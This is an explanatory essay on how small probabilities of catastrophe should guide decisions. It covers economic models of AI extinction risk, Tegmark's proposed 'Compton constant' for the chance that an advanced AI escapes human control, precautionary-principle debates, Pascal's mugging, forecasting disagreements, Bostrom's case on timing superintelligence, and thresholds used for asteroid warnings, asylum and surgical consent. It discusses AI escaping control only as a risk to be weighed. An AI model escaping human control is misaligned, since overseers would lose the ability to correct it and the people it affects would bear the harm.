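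The result depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If each doubling of consumption adds about the same amount to welfare, people should accept up to a 35 percent chance of extinction. Economists often assume that extra consumption loses its value faster, and under two common versions of this assumption, Jones gets thresholds of 4.9 and 1.9 percent. A threshold of 4.9 percent means that the slow-growing world without AI already has about 95 percent of the welfare of the world with it. Even infinite consumption would raise the two thresholds only to 7.1 and 2.6 percent, because welfare has an upper limit in these versions.

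Longer lives make a much bigger difference, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. If AI also halves the ordinary death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of the model's 100, the acceptable risks of extinction rise from 4.9 and 1.9 percent to 29 and 26.5 percent. A 10 percent chance of extinction would therefore be about twice what people should accept from an AI that only makes them rich, but about a third of what they should accept from one that also doubles their lifespans.

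Jones also gives an example where a small change in the probability reverses the decision. In a simpler model, people can run the AI for as long as they like, at a constant risk per year. With the assumption most favourable to growth and a risk of 1 percent a year, they should run it for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction overall in exchange for a 55-fold rise in consumption. At 2 percent a year, they should never turn it on. Jones says he made up these two risk levels as illustrations, but someone who really faced this choice would care a great deal whether an expert meant 1 percent or 2 percent.

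The models leave out some reasons for caution. In them, a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, and Jones notes that many people would disagree. The choice is also between using AI now and never using it. An online extension of the paper, also titled *‘The AI Dilemma’*, adds the option of pausing to work on safety and lets the economy grow by other means. These changes weaken the case for accepting a high risk.

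### What is it worth to remove a 1 percent risk?

In a second paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that people will develop AI anyway and asks how much they should spend to make it safer. Jones starts with the roughly $10 million value that American government agencies put on a life when they assess safety rules. At that value, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than a year of American output per person, which is about $85,000. Spread over the 10 or 20 years before the danger arrives, it is roughly 5 to 10 percent of output a year.

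Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent and led Americans to give up nearly 4 percent of a year's output by limiting their activity. He doesn't rely on the comparison, since the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4 percent was the right amount. His calculation counts only people alive today. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending against catastrophes, without any appeal to the interests of people in the distant future.

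The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk. To work out what to spend, Jones also needs to know how much of the risk spending can remove, which he has to assume. In his main case, the risk is 1 percent and arrives in ten years, no amount of spending can remove more than half of it, and spending a full year's output would remove a quarter of it. The model's best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for ten years, which reduces the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

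If the initial risk is 0.5 percent, the best share of output to spend on reducing it is 8.3 percent. If the risk is 2 percent, the best share is 23.2 percent. In the main case, the best share falls from 15.8 to 5.9 percent if spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk. Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk at random between 0 and 2 percent and varying the other assumptions. The average best share was 8.1 percent, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

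These shares are hard to reconcile with the assumptions behind them, at least in the March 2025 version of the paper. Spending a year's output costs $85,000 per person and removes a quarter of the total risk, so it is justified only if the risk is at least 3.4 percent ($85,000 divided by a quarter of $10 million). A 1 percent risk is well below that. The recommended policy also costs more than it is worth, since spending 15.8 percent of output for ten years costs about $134,000 per person and reduces the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000.

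The model appears to weigh the benefit against one year of lost consumption, even though the spending lasts ten years. If all ten years count, the same equations give best shares of 8.3, 15.8 and 23.2 percent for risks of 5, 10 and 20 percent. The best share still grows with the risk, but it is zero for a 1 percent risk.

The $100,000 calculation still holds, and it can justify heavy spending on precautions that work better than those in Jones's main case. For example, a research programme might cost a thousandth of output for ten years, or $850 per person, and remove a tenth of the risk. Its threshold would be 0.085 percent, so it would be well worth the money if the risk were 1 percent. Economists can't establish whether such a programme exists by valuing lives, because that is a question about r.

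A more sweeping claim in Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) has the same problem. They find that society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of its consumption every year to avoid the risk, even when they use probabilities of 1 percent to represent the AI researcher Yann LeCun's very low estimates. They conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal." But their comparison assumes that the payment makes a good outcome certain. Present spending may well be much too low, but to show that, they would also need evidence of how much risk the next billion dollars would remove.

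### Compton's three in a million

One of the leaders of the American atomic bomb project supposedly set a limit on the acceptable chance of destroying the world. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic explosion could make the nitrogen in the air undergo nuclear fusion, releasing enough energy to set the whole atmosphere on fire. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run the laboratory at Los Alamos, took the worry to his superior, Arthur Compton.

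The limit comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than "approximately three in one million," and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her article at length.

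That limit would have been strict, at least by the standards of the time. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, fewer than the war killed on an average day. The limit looks much less strict if we count the generations who would never have been born. Buck also quotes Compton as saying it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than "to run the chance of drawing the final curtain on mankind," which, taken literally, rules out even a one-in-a-million chance.

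There are good reasons to doubt the story. The science writer Philip Ball, in Nautilus, wonders how much of the interview took place, since many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, was more dismissive. In the 1970s, after a professor of radiation physics repeated the three-in-a-million figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Bethe replied that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities," he wrote, "it is simply impossible." In a 1991 interview, which the journalist John Horgan later published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe said that Compton had never seen his calculations, or the better ones that the physicist Emil Konopinski made later.

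The calculations support Bethe. Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin compared the energy that fusion would add to a heated region of air with the energy the region would lose as radiation. They found that the losses were always larger, so the reaction would die out. This kind of comparison gives a safety margin, not a probability. To get a figure such as three in a million, someone would have had to estimate the chance that the physicists had made a mistake, and there is no sign that anyone made such an estimate.

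The fear predates Buck's magazine article. Bethe confirmed that Oppenheimer went to see Compton about it, and Bethe (1946) responded to public discussion of the danger 13 years earlier. Compton may well have insisted on reassurance before going ahead. But her article is the only source for the number, and later writers haven't always copied it correctly. Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

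### Tegmark's Compton constant

Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants AI companies to follow what he takes to be Compton's example. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports that he and three of his students have proposed that companies calculate a "Compton constant," the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. The article also gives Compton's figure as one in three million. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," Tegmark said. "They have to calculate the percentage." He said his own calculations gave a 90 percent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. He argued that if several companies agreed on a figure, it would create the political will for global safety rules.

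Tegmark is asking companies for an estimate, whereas Compton's three in a million was a limit. A company that published a Compton constant of 2 percent would still have to say what figure would make it stop. The estimate would be much harder to produce than the one in Buck's story. The Los Alamos physicists could put an upper bound on the energy from known reactions, but nobody has comparable equations for whether a machine cleverer than its makers will stay under their control. Companies would have to choose their own assumptions and would have a strong financial interest in a low answer. The proposal would work better if companies also had to publish their assumptions, so that outsiders could change one and see whether the result crossed a threshold they cared about.

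Even a very rough figure would be enough for some decisions. Suppose Tegmark's 90 percent is ten times too high and losing control would mean extinction. A 9 percent risk would still be above Jones's thresholds of 4.9 and 1.9 percent for an AI that only makes people richer, but well below his 29 percent threshold for one that also doubles their lifespans.

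## Does the argument from a small chance prove too much?

People who call for action against "even a 1 percent chance" of disaster are giving an argument, usually without stating one of its steps. In full it goes:

1. The catastrophe would do enormous harm.
2. There is at least a small chance of it, such as 1 percent.
3. That chance of that much harm is enough to justify the precaution.
4. Therefore, we should take the precaution.

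Speakers tend to leave out the third premise, which depends on the precaution's drawbacks and effectiveness as well as on the danger. An argument proves too much when it would also support a conclusion that nobody accepts. Critics say this one would support both a precaution and its opposite, and would oblige people to obey anyone who makes a big enough threat, however implausible. Others deny that anyone knows the second premise to be true of AI, or object that the third leaves out the people who will die while everyone waits.

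### When the precaution is dangerous too

The precautionary principle has a weak and a strong version. Under the weak version, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for inaction, and Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, does not object to it. The strong version requires governments to regulate anything that might harm people or the environment, however weak the evidence and however high the expense. Sunstein argues that this version gives no guidance because "it forbids all courses of action, including inaction."

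A country that bans nuclear power removes the risk of a meltdown but will probably burn more coal, which warms the climate. A regulator that insists on long trials keeps dangerous drugs off the market but also keeps good ones from patients who need them. The expense of regulation can also cause deaths, since people with less money tend to be less healthy. Sunstein gives the example of a tighter American limit on arsenic in drinking water, which would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved as few as six lives. Estimates of how much regulatory spending leads to one extra death ran from $7 million to $50 million, so the limit might itself have caused between 4 and 29 deaths a year. Sunstein doesn't vouch for these estimates, and the limit might have saved many more than six people. But his argument only requires that the deaths be possible, because the strong principle treats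 a speculative risk as reason enough for precaution.

Sunstein raises a similar objection to Dick Cheney's one percent doctrine in his book *Worst-Case Scenarios*. Jeremy Waldron, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, explains that Sunstein thinks the doctrine leaves out too much of the harm and expense of averting an unlikely catastrophe. Waldron points to Iraq, where the invasion led to civil war and an occupation so expensive that the United States could no longer use force to support the doctrine anywhere else. According to City Journal's review, Sunstein also worries that a long war to prevent another September 11 could create more potential terrorists.

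The philosopher Neil Manson attacked an even more demanding rule, which he called the catastrophe principle. Turner and Hartzell (2004) explain in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that this rule requires a remedy whenever an activity could possibly be catastrophic. Manson objected that the remedy could always be catastrophic too. For example, nobody can prove that banning a pesticide won't start a war through some long chain of events. His objection seems decisive against anyone who takes a small probability to mean only that a catastrophe is possible, and argues for action on that basis.

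Requiring a 1 percent chance, rather than a bare possibility, rules out most such fantasies but doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose a company develops a wheat that resists a spreading fungus. If farmers grow it, there is a 1 percent chance of an ecological collapse that kills ten million people. If the government bans it, there is a 1 percent chance that the fungus causes a famine that kills ten million. Under a rule of preventing any catastrophe with at least a 1 percent chance, the government would have to both ban the wheat and allow it. Cheney's rule is no better, since the government would have to act as if both disasters were certain.

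### Comparing the risks

The obvious reply is to compare the two dangers. Banning the wheat and allowing it each carry 100,000 expected deaths, so the government can decide on ordinary grounds, such as the price of bread. If new evidence cuts the chance of famine to 0.2 percent, a ban prevents 100,000 expected deaths and causes 20,000, so the government should ban the wheat. If the chance of famine is still 1 percent but smuggled seed means that a ban would only halve the ecological risk, the ban prevents 50,000 expected deaths and causes 100,000. It would then be justified only if the ecological risk without a ban were above 2 percent.

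This reply works only with real estimates. If scientists give both dangers a probability of "at least 1 percent" and mean only that each is likely enough to worry about, the government can't tell whether the two are equally likely or one is 20 times as likely as the other.

Perfectly balanced risks are probably rare, though. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes Alan Randall's reply that Sunstein attacks a straw man. Most versions of the principle apply only to severe harms, and in the historical cases their defenders cite, the harms of regulating and not regulating were usually unequal. Asbestos, for example, caused lung disease for years while regulators waited for proof.

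Sunstein also supports some precaution against catastrophe. In *Laws of Fear*, he proposes a narrow "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for the most serious risks, alongside close attention to costs and benefits. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he argues that people sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss from a catastrophe is, and that politicians delay when the costs come now and the benefits come much later. Both are reasons to take a 1 percent chance of disaster more seriously than people naturally would.

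Another reply limits which catastrophes count. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule it is far too cautious. Offered a choice between an option worth 7 or 6 and another worth 15 or 5, it picks the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner therefore uses it only when four conditions hold:

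- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The people deciding care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum they can guarantee.
- The options they would reject have unacceptable worst outcomes.
- The outcomes they consider are realistic.

The last condition answers Manson's objection, because a war that starts with a pesticide ban isn't a realistic outcome. Many defenders of precaution set a similar condition. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster reports that Henry Shue calls his version the "anti-paranoia requirement."

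Requiring threats to be realistic doesn't settle the wheat case, because both disasters are plausible. The condition about gains is also hard to meet for AI, since many people care a great deal about the medicines it might produce. Gardiner's rule is for cases without reliable probabilities, so anyone who relies on it has no use for the 1 percent, except perhaps to say that a threat is credible. A threat may also be credible without being likely. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Resnik, who defends a similar principle, thinks people might accept a threat as plausible even though they consider it almost impossible.

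A defender of precaution who refused to trade any catastrophic risk for any ordinary benefit would have to rule out most of ordinary life, because almost everything people do carries some such risk. A business trip, for example, could spread a new virus. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson 2018) proves several impossibility results that illustrate how hard it is to reconcile the principle with accepting any such trade-offs.

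### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

In the seventeenth century Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because unbelief might lead to eternal suffering. If the loss is infinite, multiplying it by any probability above zero still gives an infinite expected loss, so it doesn't matter how unlikely God's existence is. The standard objection is that there are many possible gods. Turner and Hartzell write that, for all anyone knows, God rewards people who follow the evidence and punishes those who believe in order to avoid harm. Manson's objection to the catastrophe principle has the same form.

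Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2007, gets a similar result without infinity. A stranger asks you for five dollars and threatens to kill a vast number of people by magic if you refuse. Suppose you think there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that he can do it. If he threatens a quadrillion people, refusing carries an expected loss of 1,000 lives, which surely outweighs five dollars. If you decide that the chance is a million times smaller, he can threaten a million times as many people. Someone who decides only by multiplying probability by harm will therefore always end up paying.

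The argument from a small chance also relies on a huge harm to make up for a low probability. But 1 percent is ten billion times as large as one in a trillion, and sensible people guard against chances much smaller than 1 percent. Most homeowners insure against fire, although well under 1 percent of homes burn in a typical year. Sunstein mentions smoke alarms, seatbelts and motorcycle helmets as ordinary precautions against accidents that probably won't happen.

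Shrinking the stakes shows how the two arguments differ. A one-in-a-trillion chance of killing all eight billion people now alive is an expected loss of 0.008 lives. At the $10 million per life that American agencies use, removing that risk is worth about $80,000 to the entire world. The mugger therefore has to claim an absurd number of victims. But a 1 percent chance of death is alarming even when only one life is at stake, and hardly anyone would board an aircraft with a 1 percent chance of crashing.

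This defence works only if the 1 percent is a real estimate. An engineer who has tested 300 valves and seen 3 fail can say "there's a 1 percent chance that this valve will fail" without making the mugger's argument. Someone else may say "1 percent" because it is the smallest number that comes to mind. If you ask them whether the chance could be one in a billion, and they answer that the catastrophe would still be possible, they can't defend their argument by pointing out that 1 percent is much bigger than one in a trillion.

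On the threshold reading, "there's a 1 percent chance" means that the event is likely enough to require action. Using it as the second premise therefore assumes the argument's conclusion. The speaker needs some independent reason to think that the probability is above the action threshold.

That reason doesn't have to produce a precise figure. Yoshua Bengio's argument about extinction is backed by a rough estimate, the 20 percent he gave in 2023, although that estimate may be a poor one.

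### Does the number have any basis?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody has an estimate good enough for this purpose. They reject past events as a guide and find no established theory to use instead. Some researchers have tried to predict how much computing power a human-level AI will need by assuming that it will need as much as the human brain has. Narayanan and Kapoor find this assumption tenuous, and even if it were right, it would not show whether people would lose control of the AI. Forecasters are left with their own judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers."

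Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence is a months-long tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent, and the forecasting experts' was 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12 percent or more, and a quarter of the forecasting experts gave almost zero. The participants had a financial incentive to persuade each other, yet few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer.

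They also suspect that the figures are too high. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers in the first place, and then spend their time with others who think the same. Scoring may matter too. Under one common rule, a forecaster who gives zero to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, whereas giving 1 percent to something that never happens costs very little. Someone torn between 0.01 percent and 1 percent therefore has a reason to say 1 percent. (Nobody would be around to hand out the penalty for extinction, and the two admit that they don't know what forecasters really do when they are this uncertain.)

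Their objection is partly political. A government that stops companies from releasing AI models openly, for instance, is limiting people's freedom and owes them an explanation. They don't think an expert's hunch is an adequate explanation, even if the hunch is right.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, defends probabilities for events that look unique. No country had left the eurozone by 2015, but he points out that forecasters could treat a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency, all of which had happened before. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such methods work in geopolitics, but argue that extinction by AI is much further from any precedent and that training forecasters can't make up for a lack of useful evidence.

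Another common defence of subjective probability is that people who decline to give a number still have to make a judgment. A government that rejects a precaution with an action threshold of 1 percent is acting as if the chance of disaster is below 1 percent, and it needs a reason for that too. This seems right, but it shows only that both sides have to rely on judgment, not that either side's judgment is reliable.

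How much the disagreement matters depends on the proposal. If a precaution is worth taking once the risk reaches 0.1 percent, both of the tournament's medians are high enough to justify it, but neither is if the threshold is 5 percent. The disagreement matters most when the threshold is around 1 percent, because the AI experts' median is above that and the forecasting experts' median is below it. Someone who says that "even 1 percent" justifies a particular policy may therefore have picked a threshold at which the case for the policy depends on which group of experts is right.

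### Who has to prove what?

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio puts the burden of proof on those who aren't worried, because the stakes are so high that he wants "very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about." He thinks extinction would be so bad that it deserves special attention, if only to make sure that its probability is infinitesimal. He argues that nobody knows how to ensure that an AI smarter than people behaves as its developers intend, and that many of the arguments for not worrying are intuitions without a convincing chain of reasoning.

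This is a good answer to anyone who concludes "we can ignore it" from "you can't prove it's 10 percent," because a lack of evidence for a high probability isn't evidence for a low one. Drug companies already have to show that a new medicine is safe, and Bengio cites thalidomide, which caused birth defects, as a reason not to trust companies to protect the public without such rules.

Drug regulators ask for a set of trials, not for proof that the risk is infinitesimal, a standard no drug could meet. Sunstein makes this complaint about strong precaution in general. The same demand would also rule out the precautions, since nobody can show that halting AI research has no chance of ending badly. The philosopher Hans Jonas, an early advocate of precaution, wanted people to give more weight to prophecies of doom than to prophecies of bliss, but as Turner and Hartzell point out, he didn't say how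 much more. Similarly, Bengio's burden of proof supports safety research and testing, which cost little compared with the danger, but it doesn't settle whether a government should delay a useful technology by six months or by thirty years.

### The price of waiting

Delaying superintelligent AI can also lead to deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) argues that people should often accept the risk of developing it, even on very high estimates of the danger. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. The patient is in danger either way. Some critics compare developing superintelligence to Russian roulette instead, but a player who puts down the gun is safe. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them.

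In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average. If AI goes well, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Launching it with a probability x of disaster raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. If AI would extend people's remaining lives only from 40 years to 60, the limit falls to 33 percent.

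These limits assume that a year of life is worth the same however many years someone already has. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, although the bet leaves their life expectancy unchanged. The model also includes only two choices, to launch now or never. Bengio had already suggested a third, to slow down and "find the cure for cancer a bit later."

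Bostrom's next model allows for this. Safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, but people go on dying in the meantime. If p is the risk today, m₀ the yearly death rate without AI, m₁ the rate after a successful launch and r the rate at which safety work reduces the risk, waiting is worthwhile only if

p(m₀ + r) > m₀ − m₁.

Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5 percent, or one death per 40 years of life, and m₁ at one per 1,400 years. At these rates, if the risk is 1 percent, waiting makes sense only if safety work removes more than about 91 percent of the remaining risk each year. If the risk is 10 percent, safety work has to remove about 20 percent a year. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is a little over nine years, and the remaining risk at launch is still about 19 percent.

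So in this model, even a year's delay that removed a 1 percent risk would be a mistake, because 2.5 percent of people would die during that year. This challenges anyone who thinks a 1 percent risk is obviously too high. But the model applies the 2.5 percent rate equally to a child and a ninety-year-old. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8 percent of the world's population. At that rate, a year's delay that removed a 1 percent risk would save about 80 million lives in expectation, while 62 million people would die during the delay. The model therefore overstates deaths during a short delay by a factor of about three, though the gap would narrow over a longer delay as today's population aged.

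The result also depends on whose lives count. Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which considers only people who already exist. If the billions who might live later also count, extinction is a much greater loss and the case for waiting is stronger. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, if future people count, even very long delays could be best if they made extinction less likely. Counting future people doesn't rule out every gamble, however. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the one-off risk of launching AI with the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity to take.

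In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the kind of acceleration that Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* favours "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A commenter in the online discussion of Bostrom's paper predicted that people would use a narrow calculation to support a vague sense that faster is better. Someone who appears to be Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it might be part of a more plausible position.

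Bostrom favours a late pause in many of his scenarios, an approach he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." Once developers have a system capable of superhuman work, they can study it directly and use it to help with safety research, so he expects a pause of a few months at that stage to reduce the risk more than an equally long pause earlier.

He also lists ways a pause could backfire, some of them catastrophic risks of the kind Sunstein and Manson had in mind. A pause could push AI work into secret military programmes, or require enforcement that ends in totalitarian rule. Computer hardware could keep improving during the pause, making progress explosive once it ends. He thinks a voluntary pause by the leading company would avoid many of these dangers, because it needs no new enforcement authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that the leading company is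 only a few months ahead, so such a pause could not last long.

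## Which rules name a small percentage as the point where action starts?

People who say that "even a 1 percent chance" of disaster is too much rarely say what should happen at 1 percent or who decides whether the chance has reached it. Some institutions settle both in advance. Astronomers formally warn the United Nations when an asteroid has more than a 1 percent chance of hitting Earth, and American forecasters assign named risk levels to tornado probabilities as low as 2 percent. Judges have also discussed small percentages in asylum and medical cases, but the figures in the two best-known rulings aren't really cutoffs.

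### The 1 percent asteroid warning

The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) is a group of observatories and orbit specialists who track asteroids and calculate their paths. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings together the space agencies that might try to deflect one. Both began work in 2014. They agreed on three thresholds, which they presented to a UN committee in their *Status report by the International Asteroid Warning Network* (2017).

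| Response | Chance of impact | Size of asteroid | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | Above 1% | Above 10 metres | No limit |
| Preparations on the ground begin | Above 10% | Above 20 metres | Within 20 years |
| SMPAG starts planning space missions | Above 1% | Above 50 metres | Within 50 years |

IAWN and SMPAG call the 1 percent threshold a compromise between being too alarmist and warning too late. They also liked it because the public and governments can understand it, and because few asteroids ever reach it. These reasons don't show that 1 percent is better than 0.5 or 2 percent, but the rule can be useful without an optimal number as long as everyone knows the number beforehand.

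Astronomers first reported the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. Teams at NASA, the European Space Agency and the independent service NEODyS each calculated the chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032. That chance passed 1 percent on 27 January 2025. Once all three teams agreed that it had, the International Asteroid Warning Network began preparing its first formal warning (IAWN, 2025).

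IAWN's warning, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), went out on 29 January and put the chance of impact at 1.3 percent. The asteroid was probably 40 to 90 metres across, and at the larger end of that range it could cause blast damage 50 kilometres away. The UN's space office passed the information on to national delegations.

At a meeting on 4 February, IAWN (2025) decided to send its next formal notice if the chance of impact rose above 10 percent, fell below 1 percent, or was still above 1 percent when the asteroid faded from view around April. The chance rose to 1.9 percent in early February and peaked at 3.1 percent on 18 February. Under these rules the rise didn't call for any new step, though newspaper readers might well have found 3.1 percent more than twice as worrying as 1.3 percent.

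The space agencies had a harder decision because they didn't know whether the asteroid was bigger than 50 metres. After reviewing the evidence on 5 and 6 February, they concluded that it was too early to act and chose to keep monitoring the probability and the size, according to SMPAG's *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025). The published threshold made clear that they needed to know the asteroid's size, but they still had to use some judgment.

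By 21 February the chance was below 1 percent, and by 23 February it was 0.004 percent, or about 1 in 26,000. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) gave the all-clear the next day.

The chance tripled shortly before it collapsed, which is normal for an asteroid that is going to miss. Suppose astronomers know only that the asteroid will cross somewhere on a line 100 Earths long, with every position equally likely. Earth takes up 1 percent of the line, so the chance of impact is 1 percent. Better observations shorten the line to 33 Earths, and if Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3 percent. When the next observations shorten the line again and Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to almost nothing. IAWN had explained in its January warning that the figure might climb to a couple of tens of percent but would more likely fall back below 1 percent.

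If every warning went out at exactly a 1 percent chance of impact, about 99 in 100 would be false alarms. That is tolerable because the response is mild. According to WBHM's *Astronomers are tracking an asteroid that could hit Earth in 2032*, the warning was meant to get astronomers to collect as much information as possible. Dick Cheney's rule would instead have required treating the impact as certain. Preparing towns for an impact is much more disruptive than observing an asteroid, so it makes sense that the threshold for it is higher, at 10 percent.

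The thresholds also apply only to Earth. After the all-clear, 2024 YR4 still had some chance of hitting the Moon, but IAWN (2026) concluded that impacts elsewhere don't require a formal alert, though it might raise the level of warning if people were in danger there. IAWN's *2024 YR4* (2026) reported in March that observations from the James Webb Space Telescope had since reduced the chance of a lunar impact to zero.

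### A 10 percent chance of persecution

In 1987 the US Supreme Court had to decide how likely persecution must be before someone can get asylum. The applicant was a Nicaraguan woman who had stayed in the United States longer than her visit allowed. The Nicaraguan authorities had imprisoned and tortured her brother for his political activities, and she expected them to interrogate and torture her if she went back.

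In *INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (1987), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that a fear of persecution can be well founded even if the chance of persecution is below 50 percent. American law bars the government from deporting people to a country where they would "more likely than not" face persecution. It also lets the government grant asylum to people with a "well-founded fear" of persecution, a phrase Congress took from a UN refugee treaty. An immigration judge had applied the stricter "more likely than not" test to both of Cardoza-Fonseca's claims and rejected them. The majority held that the judge should not have applied that test to her asylum claim.

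The majority illustrated this with an example from a 1966 book by the legal scholar Atle Grahl-Madsen. He imagined a country known to kill every tenth adult man or send him to a remote labour camp, and thought it obvious that anyone who escaped would have a well-founded fear of returning. The justices added that a person with only "a 10% chance of being shot, tortured, or otherwise persecuted" could still meet the standard, which they described as a "reasonable possibility" of persecution.

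The 10 percent is a frequency in Grahl-Madsen's hypothetical country, not a measured risk. Nobody calculated the Nicaraguan woman's own chance of persecution. The Court left it to the immigration authorities to reconsider her evidence under the more generous test and decide whether she qualified.

The justices also did not say that 10 percent was the minimum. If a 10 percent chance of persecution is enough, the threshold could be lower, and an applicant with an 8 percent chance might also qualify. Lawyers have nevertheless treated the illustration as the rule for convenience. In *When Does Fear Become “Well-Founded?”*, Chase (2019) recalls surprising a radio reporter by saying that an applicant needs to show only a ten percent chance of persecution. The figure is useful for correcting someone who thinks the standard is 50 percent, but it makes the law sound more exact than it is, because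 an immigration judge cannot tell an 8 percent chance from a 12 percent chance by hearing testimony about threats and arrests.

It also leaves out the response each standard leads to, and, as with the asteroids, the threshold makes sense only together with that response. Someone who meets the lower standard becomes eligible for asylum, but the government can still refuse it. Someone who meets the higher standard has a right not to be sent back to the country where they fear persecution. The government's lawyers objected that asylum had the lower standard even though it is the more valuable protection and can lead to permanent residence. The Court answered that officials' freedom to refuse asylum makes up for the lower standard.

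### Should a surgeon mention a 1 percent risk?

Jerry Canterbury was a 19-year-old typist at the FBI when he had an operation on his spine in 1959. The next day he fell from his hospital bed, and a few hours later he was paralysed from the waist down. He never fully recovered. His surgeon, William Spence, had not told him that the operation could cause paralysis. When Canterbury's mother asked if the operation was serious, Spence said it was no more serious than any other.

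At the trial, Spence testified that paralysis could be expected in about 1 percent of such operations even without an accident like the fall, and called this "a very slight possibility." He thought it unwise to tell patients about the risk, because many would then refuse surgery that would have helped them. The trial judge ruled for Spence without letting the jury decide. The D.C. Circuit reversed that ruling in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972) and ordered a new trial.

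In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the D.C. Circuit held that a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would likely consider it significant when deciding whether to have the treatment. Both probability and severity matter, so "a very small chance of death or serious disablement may well be significant." But the court declined to draw a bright line and left a jury to decide whether a 1 percent chance of paralysis was large enough. When the court recalled the case in *Henderson v. Milobsky* (1978), it again treated the surgeon's silence about the 1 percent risk as raising a question, rather than as breaking a 1 percent rule.

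A footnote in the ruling compares earlier cases in which courts had required doctors to disclose a 3 percent chance of death, paralysis or other injury, and a 1 percent chance of hearing loss. Courts had not held doctors liable for failing to mention a 1.5 percent chance of losing an eye, or a 1 in 800,000 chance of a blood disease. The percentage alone probably didn't decide these cases, since doctors had to disclose the 1 percent risk to hearing but weren't held liable for omitting the higher risk to an eye. The eye case may have been decided on other grounds, though, since the D.C. Circuit also cites it for the rule that doctors needn't discuss dangers the patient already knows about.

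The Canterbury case is useful because nobody disputed the estimate. Spence himself gave the 1 percent figure, which was a share of operations. He and the judges disagreed about how large a risk had to be before a doctor should mention it, and about who should decide that. Spence thought 1 percent was too small to mention, while the judges thought it depended on what a reasonable patient would want to know.

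The threshold applies to telling the patient about a risk. A doctor may have to mention a risk even if it wouldn't, by itself, make the patient refuse the operation. For example, a patient could sensibly want to hear about a 1 percent chance of paralysis and then go ahead.

### What counts as "high risk"?

In 1996 Kenneth Calman, then England's chief medical officer, proposed a standard vocabulary for medical risks in which any risk above 1 percent is "high." Spence's "very slight possibility" was therefore right at the threshold for a high risk.

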